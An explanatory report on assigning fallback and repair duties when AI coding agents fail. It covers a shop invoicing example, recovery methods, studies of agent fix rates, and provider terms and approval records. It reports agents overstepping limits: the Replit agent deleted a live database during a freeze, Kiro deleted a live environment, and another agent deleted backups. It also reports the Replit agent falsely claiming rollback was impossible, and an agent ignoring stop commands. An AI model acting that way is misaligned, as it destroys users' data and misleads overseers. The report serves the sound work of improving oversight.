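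Assigning a person to take over also fails when an agent or script does damage quickly. If the balance script processes 500 accounts a minute and a person takes 15 minutes to respond, the script can alter 7,500 balances before anyone intervenes. No realistic response time is short enough, so the script has to stop itself at the first sign of trouble.

Other work has a deadline. Suppose the script stops at 8 p.m. and the shop sends monthly statements at 6 a.m. If the person taking over needs an hour to understand the problem and two hours to finish the job, they must start by 3 a.m. If nobody sees the alert until 9 a.m., some customers will already have received statements with corrected balances, and others will have received statements with the old ones.

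### The AWS outage

In mid-December 2025, part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, was interrupted after engineers allowed Kiro, the company's coding agent, to make changes. The Financial Times reported this in early 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. GeekWire reported both the newspaper's claims and Amazon's rebuttal, and The Decoder described the newspaper's reporting on permissions. Amazon blamed user error and said the story was inaccurate.

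| | Press account | Amazon's account |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 13 hours | "Brief" |
| What was affected | A system that customers use | Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, with no customer inquiries |
| What happened | Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" | A misconfigured role caused the disruption |
| Why it was possible | Kiro had the operator's permissions, and the engineers did not need a second person's approval | The access controls were wrong, which could happen with any tool or with manual work |
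| Other incidents | Employees said it was the second recent disruption involving AI tools | No second event affected AWS. A spokesperson later said it had occurred elsewhere in Amazon |

Amazon also called the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence", according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. The two accounts are more compatible than that word suggests, because both describe inadequate control over access. Amazon is right that a person with the same access could have caused the same damage. That access made the deletion possible, but it does not explain why the agent chose to delete a live environment, if it did, or show whether an engineer working by hand would have made the same choice.

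If the press account is correct, a trigger based on permissions would not have helped, because Kiro was allowed to do what it did. Interrupting Kiro after it deleted the environment but before it rebuilt it would have left the environment missing. Neither Amazon's statement nor GeekWire's article explains who noticed the problem, who took over or what they did during the 13 hours, so the outage provides little evidence about how well people take over from agents.

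After the incident, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production (live) systems. A second person now reviews an action before it happens, when it is still easy to refuse, but the rule does not assign anyone to take over if an approved action goes wrong.

### What an agent would have to demonstrate

The raters of *Levels of Automated Code Generation (LACG)* found no tool configuration that met the fallback criterion for L4. Before a team accepts a claim that an agent owns the fallback for a stated task, it should see evidence that the agent, together with the software around it, can do the following:

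- Detect failures and departures from the approved conditions, including planted faults that pass the usual tests.
- Reach the agreed safe state from any point where the work might stop. Testers can interrupt it at random points and inspect the result.
- Do this when no person responds and when the model itself is unavailable. A database that discards an unfinished batch still works after the agent has lost its connection.
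- Finish before the harm exceeds a limit that the team has set.
- Leave a record that somebody else can use to continue.

Much of this depends on the surrounding software, because an agent that has crashed cannot rescue its own work.

The number of tests matters too. By the same arithmetic as for sampling the balances, a team that sees 300 successes and no failures can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 1%. For the same confidence that it is below 0.1%, the team needs about 3,000 successes and no failures. Both figures assume that the tests resemble the failures that will happen in real use, which is hard to ensure.

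VirtusLab's *Rollback is agent-driven* proposes a lower standard for agents that reverse their own faulty changes. At least 95% of these reversals should succeed without human help, and the average time from detection to reversal should be under five minutes. These are sensible operating targets, but a person must still be ready for the other 5%, so by the logic of the driving standard, that person is responsible for the fallback. The time is also measured only from detection, so a fault that nobody detects does not count against the agent.

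The evidence can also go out of date. Khan and K S propose withdrawing autonomy automatically, which seems necessary for fallback in particular, because a team might otherwise discover a deterioration only when it next needed the safe stop.

### Who takes over the invoicing job

The shop can now specify who takes over each of the job's two parts if the agent cannot continue. It decides to correct the balances in batches of 500.

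| | Rounding fix on a branch | Balance script on live data |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers | Three failed test runs with no recorded cause, an edit outside the invoicing code, or two hours without a pull request | Any error in a batch, a correction larger than any in the trial run, an unexpected number of accounts, or five minutes without progress |
| Automatic stop | The session ends and the branch stays unmerged | The database discards the current batch, and the script ends and loses its access |
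| Takes over | Developer | Database administrator |
| Substitute | Reviewer | On-call engineer |
| Response time | Next working day | 15 minutes, then the alert goes to the substitute |
| Access needed | The branch, the tests and the session log | The script's record and permission to change balances |
| Work resumes when | The developer knows why the agent failed | The developer has explained the failure, and a separate query confirms which accounts are finished |

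If the reviewer has to finish the rounding fix, somebody else must review it. The on-call engineer's role as substitute is deliberately limited. The engineer may stop the script and delay the monthly statements, but may not change balances, and then keeps everything in that state until the administrator is available. This fulfills the fallback duty without requiring the engineer to know what each customer owes.

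The shop should start the script at ten on a weekday morning, several days before the statements go out. At 500 accounts a minute, the whole run takes 80 minutes, so the administrator and the developer can both stay at their desks until it finishes. This costs much less than having an expert on call at night.

Before the live run, the developer should run the script on the copy of the database and interrupt it at a random point, without telling the administrator where. The administrator then tries to finish the job using only the alert and the script's record. If it takes three hours, or the administrator has to phone the developer to find out which accounts are done, the shop needs to improve the record or choose someone else to take over.

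Even these triggers could miss the mistake with refunded orders if nobody had noticed it in the trial run.

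## Assigning the duty to repair after a change has been merged or deployed

Suppose nobody notices it. The script finishes without an error, and three weeks later the accounts department finds wrong balances on refunded orders. By then there is no unfinished work to take over, and customers have received statements, paid some of them and placed new orders.

### Five ways to repair

Reverting code means adding a new change that undoes an earlier one. Software can usually write this change automatically, unless somebody has since edited the same lines. Customers notice no difference until the team deploys the reverted code.

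Rolling back a deployment restores an earlier version of the program to the servers. This often takes only minutes because that version already exists. But the fault is still in the main code, so the next deployment will bring it back unless somebody first reverts the change or fixes the fault.

Switching off a feature works only if the developer prepared for it. The shop could deploy both ways of rounding and choose between them with a setting called a feature flag. If the new rounding goes wrong, the on-call engineer changes the setting to restore the old rounding.

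Restoring data replaces the current records with a backup copy. A corrective change fixes the fault while keeping everything that has happened since, but it is usually the slowest method because somebody has to understand the fault first.

| Method | Can software do it without asking anyone? | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Reverting code | It can prepare the change, but tests and a reviewer should come before the merge | Good work that was part of the same change |
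| Rolling back a deployment | Yes, if the earlier version can still use the current data | Other improvements in the same release |
| Switching off a feature | Yes, if the team has tested the program with the feature off | Use of the feature |
| Restoring data | It can restore to a separate copy, but a person should decide whether to replace the live data | Everything recorded since the backup |
| Writing a corrective change | An agent can write it, but it needs the same checks as any other change | Nothing if it is right, though a wrong one adds a second fault |

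Automated repair is safest where a mistaken repair does little harm and is easy to undo. If a monitor wrongly rolls back the invoicing service, some tax is off by a cent for an afternoon until the shop redeploys the new version, whereas wrongly restoring last night's database erases today's orders. Even a low-risk repair can do harm if it repeats, as it did when the healthcare platform's monitor kept "repairing" work that was running normally. A monitor should therefore attempt a repair only once before alerting a person.

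### Why reverting the code leaves the balances wrong

Take a customer who owed the shop €20.00 when the script ran. The script deducted €0.02 for an order that the shop had already refunded, leaving €19.98. The customer has since bought something for €15.00 and now owes €34.98.

Reverting the script's code doesn't help, because the script has already run. Reverting the rounding code would bring back the original fault. Copying the old balance from a backup would set the account to €20.00 and erase the new purchase. The correct repair adds €0.02, which brings the balance to €35.00. To do this for every affected account, the administrator needs a record of what the script changed and by how much.

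A backup can supply the old balances if the script's record is incomplete, but it may no longer exist. Railway, a company that hosts applications and databases, offers daily backups that it keeps for 6 days, weekly ones for 27 and monthly ones for 89. Three weeks after the script ran, every daily backup from before it would be gone. The last weekly backup from before it would be between 21 and 28 days old, so it might have expired too.

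If there is a usable backup, the administrator should load it onto a separate server and only read the old balances from it. The shop should not replace the live database with the backup, because at 500 orders a day, that would erase 10,500 orders.

No repair method can recall a statement that a customer has read or a payment that has left a bank account. The shop can issue a credit, send a corrected statement or decide not to collect two cents. These decisions belong to the product owner and the accounts department, and the repair is incomplete if it only corrects the database.

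### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a freeze on changes and told the agent not to proceed without his approval, but it deleted the live database. According to Fortune (2025), the deletion erased data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

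The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin wrote in a July 19 post that "the rollback did work", as quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025).

Replit's own documentation contradicted the agent. According to a passage quoted in The Stack, a rollback returns an application to an earlier checkpoint and covers database changes. A rollback also discards the conversation with the AI, so anyone investigating such an incident should save a copy first. TechTarget reported that Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, said the agent gave the false answer because it "didn't have access to the proper internal docs".

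The false claim still delayed recovery, according to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page, and heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that Lemkin lost around 100 hours of working time.

Most of the public account comes from Lemkin's own posts. The Stack notes that he did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, and doubts that a quickly built test project counts as "production". Reports also disagree about why the agent created some fake records. Huang (2026) writes in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* that the agent made them to cover up the deletion, but The Register places Lemkin's complaints about fake data before the deletion. The false claim about the rollback does not depend on either point.

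Lemkin got his information about the repair from the agent that had caused the damage. He later told Fortune that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent's claims. A team can prepare for this by keeping its recovery instructions where the agent cannot change them, and by requiring a person to try the documented restore before anyone declares data lost.

Replit responded mainly by making another deletion less likely. Heise online reported that Replit used one database for preview, testing and production at the time of the incident. Replit then began to separate the development and production databases, and according to SaaStr, its agent can work only in development by default. Replit's later documentation says that each published application has its own production database. Someone still has to know how and when to restore that database.

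### When the backups disappear too

In February 2026, Alexey Grigorev lost his database and its backups while using Claude Code to move a website to AWS. He describes the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, written under the name alexeyondata. He let Claude Code run Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure based on a file listing what already exists. That file was on his old computer, so Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure and began creating duplicates.

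Grigorev told the agent to delete the duplicates, then gave it an archive containing the old file. The agent unpacked the archive, replaced the current file with the old one and ran a command to destroy everything listed in the old file. This deleted his live course platform, including two and a half years of students' work, and the automatic backups.

Grigorev had the duty to restore the database, but only AWS could do it. Its support staff found a copy that he couldn't see from his own account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. He had upgraded to a faster support plan that night, which added about 10% to his cloud costs. Fortune reported that he later wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent".

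He now keeps separate backups that a Terraform command cannot delete. Every night, an automated job also builds a new database from the latest backup and runs a simple query on it. The query shows that the new database opens and returns data, but it would not detect wrong balances, since a row with a wrong amount counts the same as any other.

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, had a similar failure in April 2026. Jacobs reports in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* that an agent deleted the company's live data on Railway with a single request. The backups were on the same storage volume, so they were deleted too, and the only usable copy left was three months old. The founder began rebuilding the missing bookings with his customers from payment records, calendars and email confirmations.

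Railway eventually recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware. Before the incident, anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion requested by a program took effect at once. Railway now allows 48 hours to undo either kind of deletion. A delay like this is one of the easiest protections to provide, because people can cancel the deletion instead of having to restore the data.

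Grigorev and PocketOS both recovered their data because a provider still had a copy that they could not access themselves. Teams should not rely on this. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, July 2026) describes another case in which an agent confused a live system with a test one. In that case, the backups saved only part of the data.

### How often agent-written changes need repair

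Three studies of open-source projects followed code after it was merged, and each used a different sign that something had gone wrong.

In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) looked for later fixes to merged pull requests, starting with 6,774 by five coding agents and 5,044 by people in the same popular projects, from December 2024 to July 2025. A later pull request counted as a possible fix if it merged within 30 days, carried a "fix" label and edited at least one of the same files. Human annotators and an AI judge then decided whether it corrected the earlier change.

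Of the 4,505 agent-written changes with a full 30 days of follow-up, 22.9% had a possible fix but only 4.5% had a verified one. Half of the fixes within 30 days came in the first week. Within the same projects and period, the odds of a verified fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes as for people's (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

The odds of needing a fix are the number of changes that needed one divided by the number that did not. If 45 of every 1,000 agent-written changes need a fix, the odds are 45 to 955, or about 0.047. Dividing by the odds ratio of 1.62 gives odds of about 0.029 for human-written changes, or about 28 fixes per 1,000. These figures are only illustrative because they ignore the study's adjustment for differences between projects. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues observed lower rates over the same period, about 37 per 1,000 for agents and 23 for people.

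Their method misses fixes that took longer than 30 days, changed only other files, or were part of a pull request with a different label. It could also count an agent's work as human if nothing marked it as the agent's.

In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) counted reverts instead. The study used the same large dataset but included less popular projects, for a total of 33,596 agent pull requests and 4,027 human ones. Within 90 days of merging, 11.5% of the human changes had a revert. The rate was 6.1% for OpenAI Codex and 14.5% for Devin. GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code were between 10.5% and 12.5%, too close to the human rate to distinguish from it.

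Kraishan found reverts by searching the messages on later commits to the file that each pull request had changed most. The search misses faulty code that somebody rewrote without saying so in the commit message. As described, it could also count a revert of somebody else's change to the same file. Some of Codex's apparent advantage over people may also come from the projects that used it. Only 9,750 of the agents' pull requests came from projects in the human sample, so at least 8,000 of the 17,756 Codex changes in the revert analysis came from other projects.

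Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked individual lines of code added between May 2025 and May 2026 in 182 projects with sustained use of agents. After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of the agents' lines and 2.7% of people's. Lines by agents were not significantly more likely to change overall, and the difference in reverts was not significant either.

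Xia and Miller identified agents by names and signatures on commits, so some of the code they counted as human was probably written with unmarked AI help. They also used software to classify the purpose of each commit, and a bug fix can change lines that had no bug.

| Study | What counts | Period after merging | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Changes with a verified fix | 30 days | 3.7% | 2.3% |
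| Kraishan | Changes followed by a revert | 90 days | 6.1% to 14.5% | 11.5% |
| Xia and Miller | Lines changed by a bug fix | 180 days | 4.0% | 2.7% |

### Why the results differ

Suppose an agent adds 300 lines to an invoicing service and somebody corrects one of them a week later. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues would count the whole change as needing a fix. Xia and Miller would count one line in 300, and Kraishan would count nothing because nobody reverted the change. None of the three would count a repair made directly to customers' balances.

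The choice of measure can reverse the ranking of the agents. Codex had the highest rate of verified fixes in *Who Finishes the Job?*, at 5.5%, but the lowest rate of reverts in Kraishan's study. Devin's rates were 3.7% for verified fixes and 14.5% for reverts. Perhaps teams tend to patch Codex's mistakes and revert Devin's, or the two agents did different work in different projects. Neither study can show which explanation is right, because nobody assigned tasks to agents at random.

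The studies also sampled different projects, and two of the studies include no changes after July 2025, so their figures may not describe current agents. The studies give a team reason to expect some repairs after merging and to reserve time for them, but the team cannot use them to predict how often its own agent will make repairs necessary or how much damage will result.

Xia and Miller found one pattern that a team can act on: projects that merged more of their pull requests without review had a higher maintenance burden for agents' code relative to people's. The relative burden was about 6% higher for each additional 10 percentage points of pull requests merged without review. This is a correlation, and the project characteristics they measured explained only 6% of the variation between projects. But it fits the simple explanation that skipping checks before a merge leaves more work for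 whoever does the repairs.

### Writing a repair and having the duty to repair

Agents write many of the fixes for their own changes. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues examined 263 pairs, each made up of a merged agent-written change and its verified fix. The same agent opened the fix in 69.6% of the pairs, a person in 27.4% and a different agent in 3.0%. Among the pairs that began with a Copilot change, Copilot opened the fix in 95%.

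Xia and Miller report an apparently opposite result, that people made more than half of the bug fixes to lines written by agents. They counted changed lines instead of pull requests, so one large fix by a person could outweigh many small ones by agents. Labeling may also explain some of the difference. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues note that Codex's commits usually appear under the developer's own login, so a method that relies on names and signatures could count them as human work.

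Neither result shows who had the recovery duty. "The same agent" means the same product, which may have been running in a new session with no memory of the original change. Suppose an accounts clerk at the shop notices a wrong invoice, the product owner asks for a correction, and the developer gives the job to the agent. The agent writes the fix, the reviewer approves it and the on-call engineer deploys it. The project's history would show that an agent fixed its own mistake, but not who noticed the fault, who ordered the repair or who would have failed in their duty if nobody had repaired it.

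Takerngsaksiri and colleagues limit their claim to who wrote the fix. They also raise the problem of who will take over the code later. When people abandon code, experienced colleagues often take it over, because they learned about it while its author was still working on it. If an agent writes both the change and all its fixes, there may be nobody with that experience, and the provider may eventually withdraw the model.

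People still do some of the repair work. In the projects Xia and Miller studied, a rise of 10 percentage points in the share of code written by agents was associated with about 9% higher odds that a person's commit the following month was a correction.

Automated systems can carry out the whole recovery from some failures. A monitor can detect a rise in errors, roll back the deployment and confirm that the errors have stopped, without human intervention. The team still needs a person to handle failed rollbacks and altered data.

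### Who repairs the invoicing job

The shop assigns repairs to the invoicing service separately from repairs to customers' balances, because different people have the access and knowledge needed for each.

| | Invoicing service | Customers' balances |
|---|---|---|
| Has the duty to repair | On-call engineer | Database administrator |
| Decides what the right result is | Product owner | Product owner, with the accounts department |
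| First step | Switch off the new rounding | Stop all corrections and hold the monthly statements |
| Backup test | Run the previous version in staging with a copy of current data | Restore the latest backup to a separate server and check the balances |
| Rollback limit | One automatic rollback, then a person decides | A full restore only until the shop accepts its next order or payment |
| What the agent may do | Write a revert or a fix for review | List affected accounts and test a correction on a copy |
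| Can stop an automated repair | On-call engineer | On-call engineer or database administrator |
| The repair is complete when | The invoices worked out by hand come out right | The accounts department has checked the corrected accounts and dealt with affected statements and payments |

The on-call engineer is the first contact for both parts. If the alarm concerns balances, the engineer stops anything that is still changing them and calls the database administrator. The engineer remains responsible until the administrator confirms that they have taken over.

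The administrator should test the backup the day before the script runs by restoring it to a separate server, noting how long that takes, and checking that it contains all 40,000 accounts and that their total matches the total recorded when the backup was made. The product owner should then open ten familiar accounts. The shop should keep this backup and the script's record of every change for at least 90 days, because the fault with refunds took three weeks to appear. Neither the agent nor the script should have permission to delete them.

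The deadline for a full rollback depends on when new business begins. Suppose the shop pauses orders and payments for the 80 minutes that the script needs, and for another half hour while the accounts department checks the results. If something is wrong, the administrator can restore the whole database without losing a sale, provided the backup was made after the pause began. Once the shop reopens, the administrator has to correct accounts individually. The shop should write down the reopening time, because somebody under pressure may otherwise restore the whole database after new orders have come in.

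People must be able to stop an automated repair without the agent's cooperation. Huang describes a researcher at Meta whose AI agent began deleting her email in bulk. She sent repeated stop commands from her phone, but the agent continued until she ended the process herself. The shop's on-call engineer therefore needs a control that ends the repair and withdraws the agent's access to the database. The engineer may use it without asking anyone, even if the repair later turns out to have been correct. Restarting the repair requires the administrator's approval.

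Huang also argues that people often approve an agent's individual operations without approving their combined result. The shop could easily make this mistake when it repairs the refunded orders. The instruction "Fix the balances" leaves the agent to decide what a correct balance is. A better instruction would list the affected accounts, state the amount to add back to each, and forbid any other change.

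The correction is also a script that alters live balances, so it needs the same trial run, approvals and batches as the first one. After three weeks, another day of checking will do little harm unless the next monthly statements are about to go out, in which case the on-call engineer should delay them instead of hurrying the repair.

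## What contracts and platform records say about responsibility

While the database administrator corrects the balances, the shop's director wants to know whether the company that sold the shop its coding agent will pay for any of this, and who checked the script before it ran. Whether the company pays depends mostly on its terms of service. To find out who checked the script, the director has to look at the records on the platform where the shop keeps its code.

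### What providers promise and what they leave to users

In *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, Christoph Treude compares 14 policy documents for nine AI coding tools, as they stood on February 12, 2026. Providers generally gave users the rights to the tool's output and made them responsible for its correctness and legality. OpenAI, for example, told users that they owned the output and had to evaluate its accuracy, with human review where appropriate.

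OpenAI and Anthropic gave users only the rights they themselves had in the output, "if any". So if an agent reproduces another company's code, the user may still need that company's permission.

The documents differ more on who pays for a dispute. Some contain an indemnity, a promise to cover another party's losses from certain claims. Others cap the total amount the provider can owe.

Companies revise these documents often, so a clause that Treude read in February may no longer apply. Farrag and Saber found a current GitHub document that sent Copilot customers to terms GitHub had withdrawn in March. GitHub's general terms of service took effect on April 27, 2026. This report uses the September 1 version of the *Terms of Service* for Cursor, an AI code editor. The text was the same on October 21 as in early September, according to *Cursor Terms of Service*, a page from ConductAtlas, which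 monitors such documents.

| Provider | Terms as of | Indemnity or cap |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | February 2026 | Users cover any loss Replit suffers because of their use |
| JetBrains | February 2026 | Users cover claims about their inputs and outputs |
| OpenAI | February 2026 | OpenAI covers some claims about output for enterprise customers, but not if they ignored or switched off relevant safety features |
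| Anthropic (consumer terms) | February 2026 | Anthropic owes at most what the user paid or $100, whichever is greater |
| GitHub | April 2026 | Users cover claims about output they put into their own products, and GitHub accepts no liability for lost profits or data |
| Cursor | September 2026 | Cursor owes at most six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater |

If the shop pays Cursor $300 a month and has a valid claim, it could recover at most $1,800, and nothing for lost profits, unless the law overrides those limits. That would not pay for many days of correcting balances. The shop may have negotiated a separate contract that replaces Cursor's standard terms, so the director should first find out which document applies.

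These documents divide responsibility between the provider and its customer, which here is the shop as a whole, so the director can't learn from them which person at the shop should have noticed the refunded orders. The people who bought from the shop never agreed to the documents.

There is a good case for leaving much of the checking to users, because a provider does not know how the shop should round its tax, and the shop decides what access to give the agent. Treude accepts that this arrangement makes sense when a person supervises the tool closely, but argues that it becomes harder to justify when agents carry out long tasks by themselves. The contracts treat whatever the agent does as the user's own use of the service, however much the agent decided alone. Treude suggests attaching responsibility to particular steps instead, such as starting a task, approving a plan or deploying a change.

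### Nine events and five dimensions

Farrag and Saber took up that suggestion. They archived 121 items, including documentation for four coding agents (GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code), pages on GitHub's own controls, and 18 policy documents from seven providers. They then looked for what this material stated about nine events in the development process, along five dimensions:

- **Authority:** who may cause the event.
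- **Execution:** who performed it, and under which recorded identity.
- **Verification:** who must check, and whether anything forces them to.
- **Consequence:** whether the provider or the user bears responsibility for the output.
- **Record:** what shows afterward that the event took place.

The table below shows their findings for Copilot. It omits consequence, which falls on the user in every case. A dash means the dimension does not apply.

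| Event | Authority and execution | Verification | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task assignment | A person with permission to change the code | — | The assignment |
| Plan approval | The agent produces the plan | A person can review the plan but need not | The plan, visible in the session |
| Change authorship | The agent is the author and the person is co-author | — | A signed commit with a link to the session log |
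| Pull request creation | The agent | — | The pull request |
| Check execution | — | By default, a person must approve before automated workflows run | — |
| Review | — | Recommended | A comment, if somebody submits one |
| Approval | Somebody other than the agent and the person who assigned the task | Compulsory if the team requires approvals | A submitted review |
| Merge | A person | The agent cannot approve or merge its own pull request | The merge |
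| Deployment | Named reviewers | Compulsory if the team sets it up | An approval of the deployment |

The entry for merging needs a qualification because a user of GitHub's Copilot app can instruct an agent session to fix whatever is blocking a pull request and merge it once the project's rules allow.

The contracts are much less specific. Farrag and Saber searched all 18 policy documents for words that name the nine events. Words for five of the events, including review and merge, never appeared. Words for the other four appeared 70 times, but never to mean a step in software development. "Approval", for instance, referred to things like written approval of a legal settlement. So a contract may require the shop to check the agent's output without specifying whether to do so when approving the plan, reviewing the code or deploying it.

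### Whether a check is compulsory and who performs it

Farrag and Saber first classified checks as enforced, recommended or absent. This single scale could not describe a Cursor product in which an agent performs a compulsory check, so they instead asked separately whether a mechanism blocks work until the check is done and whether a person performs it.

| | A person performs it | Software performs it |
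|---|---|---|
| **Compelled** | A colleague must approve the pull request before anyone can merge it | Required tests must pass, or Cursor's agent must rate the change as low-risk before approving it |
| **Not compelled** | The documentation advises people to review changes before merging | Cursor's Bugbot comments on every pull request but blocks nothing |

GitHub's default setting requires a person to click a button before automated workflows run on Copilot's pull requests. A person can click it without reading the code, so this compulsory check doesn't ensure that anyone has reviewed the changes.

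Some mechanisms are hard to classify as checks by a person or by software. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier normally blocks merging a pull request that no person has approved. Farrag and Saber count this as a check by a person because a person has to lift the block, although software decides when to impose it.

Of the 18 mechanisms listed, 15 compel a check. According to the vendors, a team can switch 13 of those 15 on or off, or let some people bypass them. Vendors state the default setting for only six of the 15. A team should therefore look at its own settings before relying on the rule that a reviewer must approve every pull request. GitHub enforces that rule only if somebody has turned it on, and by default an administrator can bypass it.

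### Cursor's terms and its approving agent

Clause 1.4 of Cursor's terms makes users responsible for "evaluating, and bearing all risks associated with, the use of any Suggestions". Schneider (2025), in *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts*, dates the provision on risk to June 2025, so it was probably in the version Treude read, although his account of Cursor focuses on the indemnity.

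Cursor also offers a product, PR Routing & Approval, that does some of this evaluation. The team sets its approval criteria and a maximum risk level. The agent rates the risk of each pull request and can approve those within the limit. It withholds approval if another AI reviewer has found something that needs a person's attention. The documentation says the product does not replace a full code review.

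Under clause 1.7, users who let the service execute code without review accept all the risks and must provide their own safeguards, testing and monitoring. But approving a pull request is not obviously the same as executing code, and Farrag and Saber found no clause about agents that approve pull requests.

The terms are consistent with the product, since a user can remain responsible for an evaluation that Cursor's agent carries out. It can be hard to tell later what an approval meant, though. If the agent approves the shop's rounding fix, the approval looks the same as one from a colleague who has compared the invoices. GitHub's audit log, which lists actions taken within an organization, has a field that marks an action as an agent's. But Cursor's automations run under the account of whoever configured them or a shared team account, and Farrag and Saber found nothing to show that GitHub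 would mark the shared account as an agent's.

Bots have approved and merged changes for years. Many teams automatically merge small updates to the libraries they use, as long as the tests pass. Farrag and Saber argue that Cursor's agent is different because it judges the particular change before approving it, whereas those bots apply a fixed rule without assessing the change's content. A person can read a fixed rule and work out which updates it will let through, but it is much harder to predict which changes an agent will rate as low-risk. Claude Ship, which approves changes under a policy in ordinary language, raises the same difficulty.

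### GitHub's agent and the "output" in its terms

According to GitHub's documentation, the Copilot agent can write commits and open pull requests, but neither Copilot nor the person who asked for a change can approve it. GitHub explains that otherwise a developer could have an agent write a change and then approve it alone, which would defeat the purpose of requiring approval.

GitHub's terms define output as the "responses and suggestions" that an AI feature generates, and require the user to review, test and validate it before use. The section on AI features does not mention agents. The closest provision covers machine accounts, which people set up for automated tasks. Several people may direct such an account, but its owner is ultimately responsible for what it does.

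This wording appeared after Copilot had moved beyond code completion. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) presented the definitions as new in March 2026, and Copilot had been opening pull requests since at least mid-2025.

Large customers may have different duties from individual users. Farrag and Saber searched for 21 terms that a contract might use to require checking, such as "review" and "validate". They found an explicit duty to check for individual GitHub users, but none in three documents for customers with volume licenses. GitHub's 951-word supplement on AI services uses none of the terms, while a 647-word supplement from Sourcegraph, another maker of coding tools, states the duty explicitly. The comparison doesn't establish what large customers owe, because Farrag and Saber did not retrieve the Microsoft terms to which GitHub's supplement refers,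 and the law can impose duties that a contract leaves out.

GitHub's position on approvals has also changed. On September 1, 2026, 16 days after Farrag and Saber collected their documents, it announced that administrators could allow Copilot's code reviewer to approve pull requests. The feature is off by default.

### No record that the user carried out the check

Farrag and Saber looked at all nine events for all four tools. Their central finding is that the documentation they collected describes no record showing that the user carried out the check required by the terms. Existing records show that somebody or something took an action, such as submitting a review or merging a branch.

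GitHub's audit log, for example, has an entry for each submitted review, but the entry's documented fields do not show whether the reviewer approved the change or only commented on it, or what the reviewer examined. GitHub keeps these entries for 180 days. The pull request's page labels approvals and normally remains available longer, so the shop would probably still know who approved the rounding fix after a year. But that page doesn't show what the approver examined either. If someone reads a change carefully and merges it without submitting a review, neither the page nor the log shows that they read it.

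Records can also be misleading about who did what. Copilot's commits name the agent as author, but Claude Code posts its replies to reviewers under the developer's account, and only a label in the text distinguishes them from the developer's own replies. In some configurations, a pull request that Cursor has merged may appear on GitHub as closed without merging.

Evidence from real projects fits this finding. Farrag and Saber cite a study in which Peralta and colleagues inspected 717 agent-written pull requests by hand. They found no visible interaction on 5.5% of the merged requests and no visible reason for rejection on 33.1% of the rejected ones. Somebody may have read those changes carefully, because reading leaves no record.

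The central finding comes from a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and it concerns what companies published, not what their products or customers did. It is also a claim that something is missing, so a single overlooked page could refute it. Farrag and Saber made eight narrower claims of this kind, and other readers who rechecked the pages found that five were wrong. Those readers found nothing to overturn the central finding, but the high error rate is a reason to treat it as provisional.

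The classification of checks is also less certain than the agreement figures suggest. A second coder classified some of the mechanisms without seeing the original answers. Cohen's kappa, which like Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.81 on whether a mechanism compels a check and 0.75 on who performs it. These figures come from only 13 and 12 decisions, with one disagreement in each set, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide (0.44 to 1.00 and 0.28 to 1.00). One more disagreement would have lowered the 0.81 to about 0.6. Both disagreements concerned the rule that Copilot cannot approve its own work. The second coder could not find the quoted text in the archive, which revealed that a download had failed.

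The entry for Devin is even weaker. Farrag and Saber report that Devin's terms state no duty to check output, but they relied on the website's terms of use and did not analyze Cognition's *Master Services Agreement* (2026), the contract between Devin's maker and its customers.

### What signatures and provenance can prove

Software teams already have strong ways to prove some facts about a change. A digital signature starts with a hash, a short string calculated from the contents of a file. Changing even one character of the balance script would change its hash. The signer signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the file is the one signed with the secret key.

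Provenance is a record of where software came from and how it was built. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a specification for securing this record, and in-toto and Sigstore serve related purposes. According to Farrag and Saber, these systems can show that a step ran and which identity ran it, but not that a person reviewed the change.

The database administrator could still compare the hash of the approved script with that of the script about to run, and refuse to run it if they differ. After the incident, the shop could use the same comparison to rule out a swapped script. But the signature would be equally valid on a script that wrongly deducts two cents from a refunded order.

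What a signature proves also depends on whose key made it. Cursor's cloud agents sign every commit, and GitHub marks these commits with a badge confirming that they came from Cursor. The badge identifies the product but doesn't show whether a person or an agent wrote the code. If the shop's agent can use the developer's key, a signature doesn't show which of them signed. Even a signed statement that a second person approved the script would prove only that they approved it, and they may not have opened any of the invoices.

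### What the shop should record

Suppose the product owner approved the balance script's trial run by clicking a button. The accounts department had listed some unusual kinds of account to check, but nobody had thought of partly refunded orders. The table compares the record the click would leave with one that would be more useful three weeks later.

| | Bare approval | Fuller record |
|---|---|---|
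| Who and when | Product owner, Monday at 4:12 p.m. | Product owner, Monday at 4:12 p.m. |
| What the approval covers | "Balance correction" | The script's version and hash, and the trial run on Sunday night's copy of the database |
| Evidence examined | Nothing recorded | 20 accounts with discounts, 20 with full refunds and the 20 largest changes, listed by account number |
| Judgment | "Approved" | The new balances in all 60 accounts follow the agreed rounding rule |
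| Limits | Nothing recorded | No other kinds of account examined, and no invoices more than two years old |

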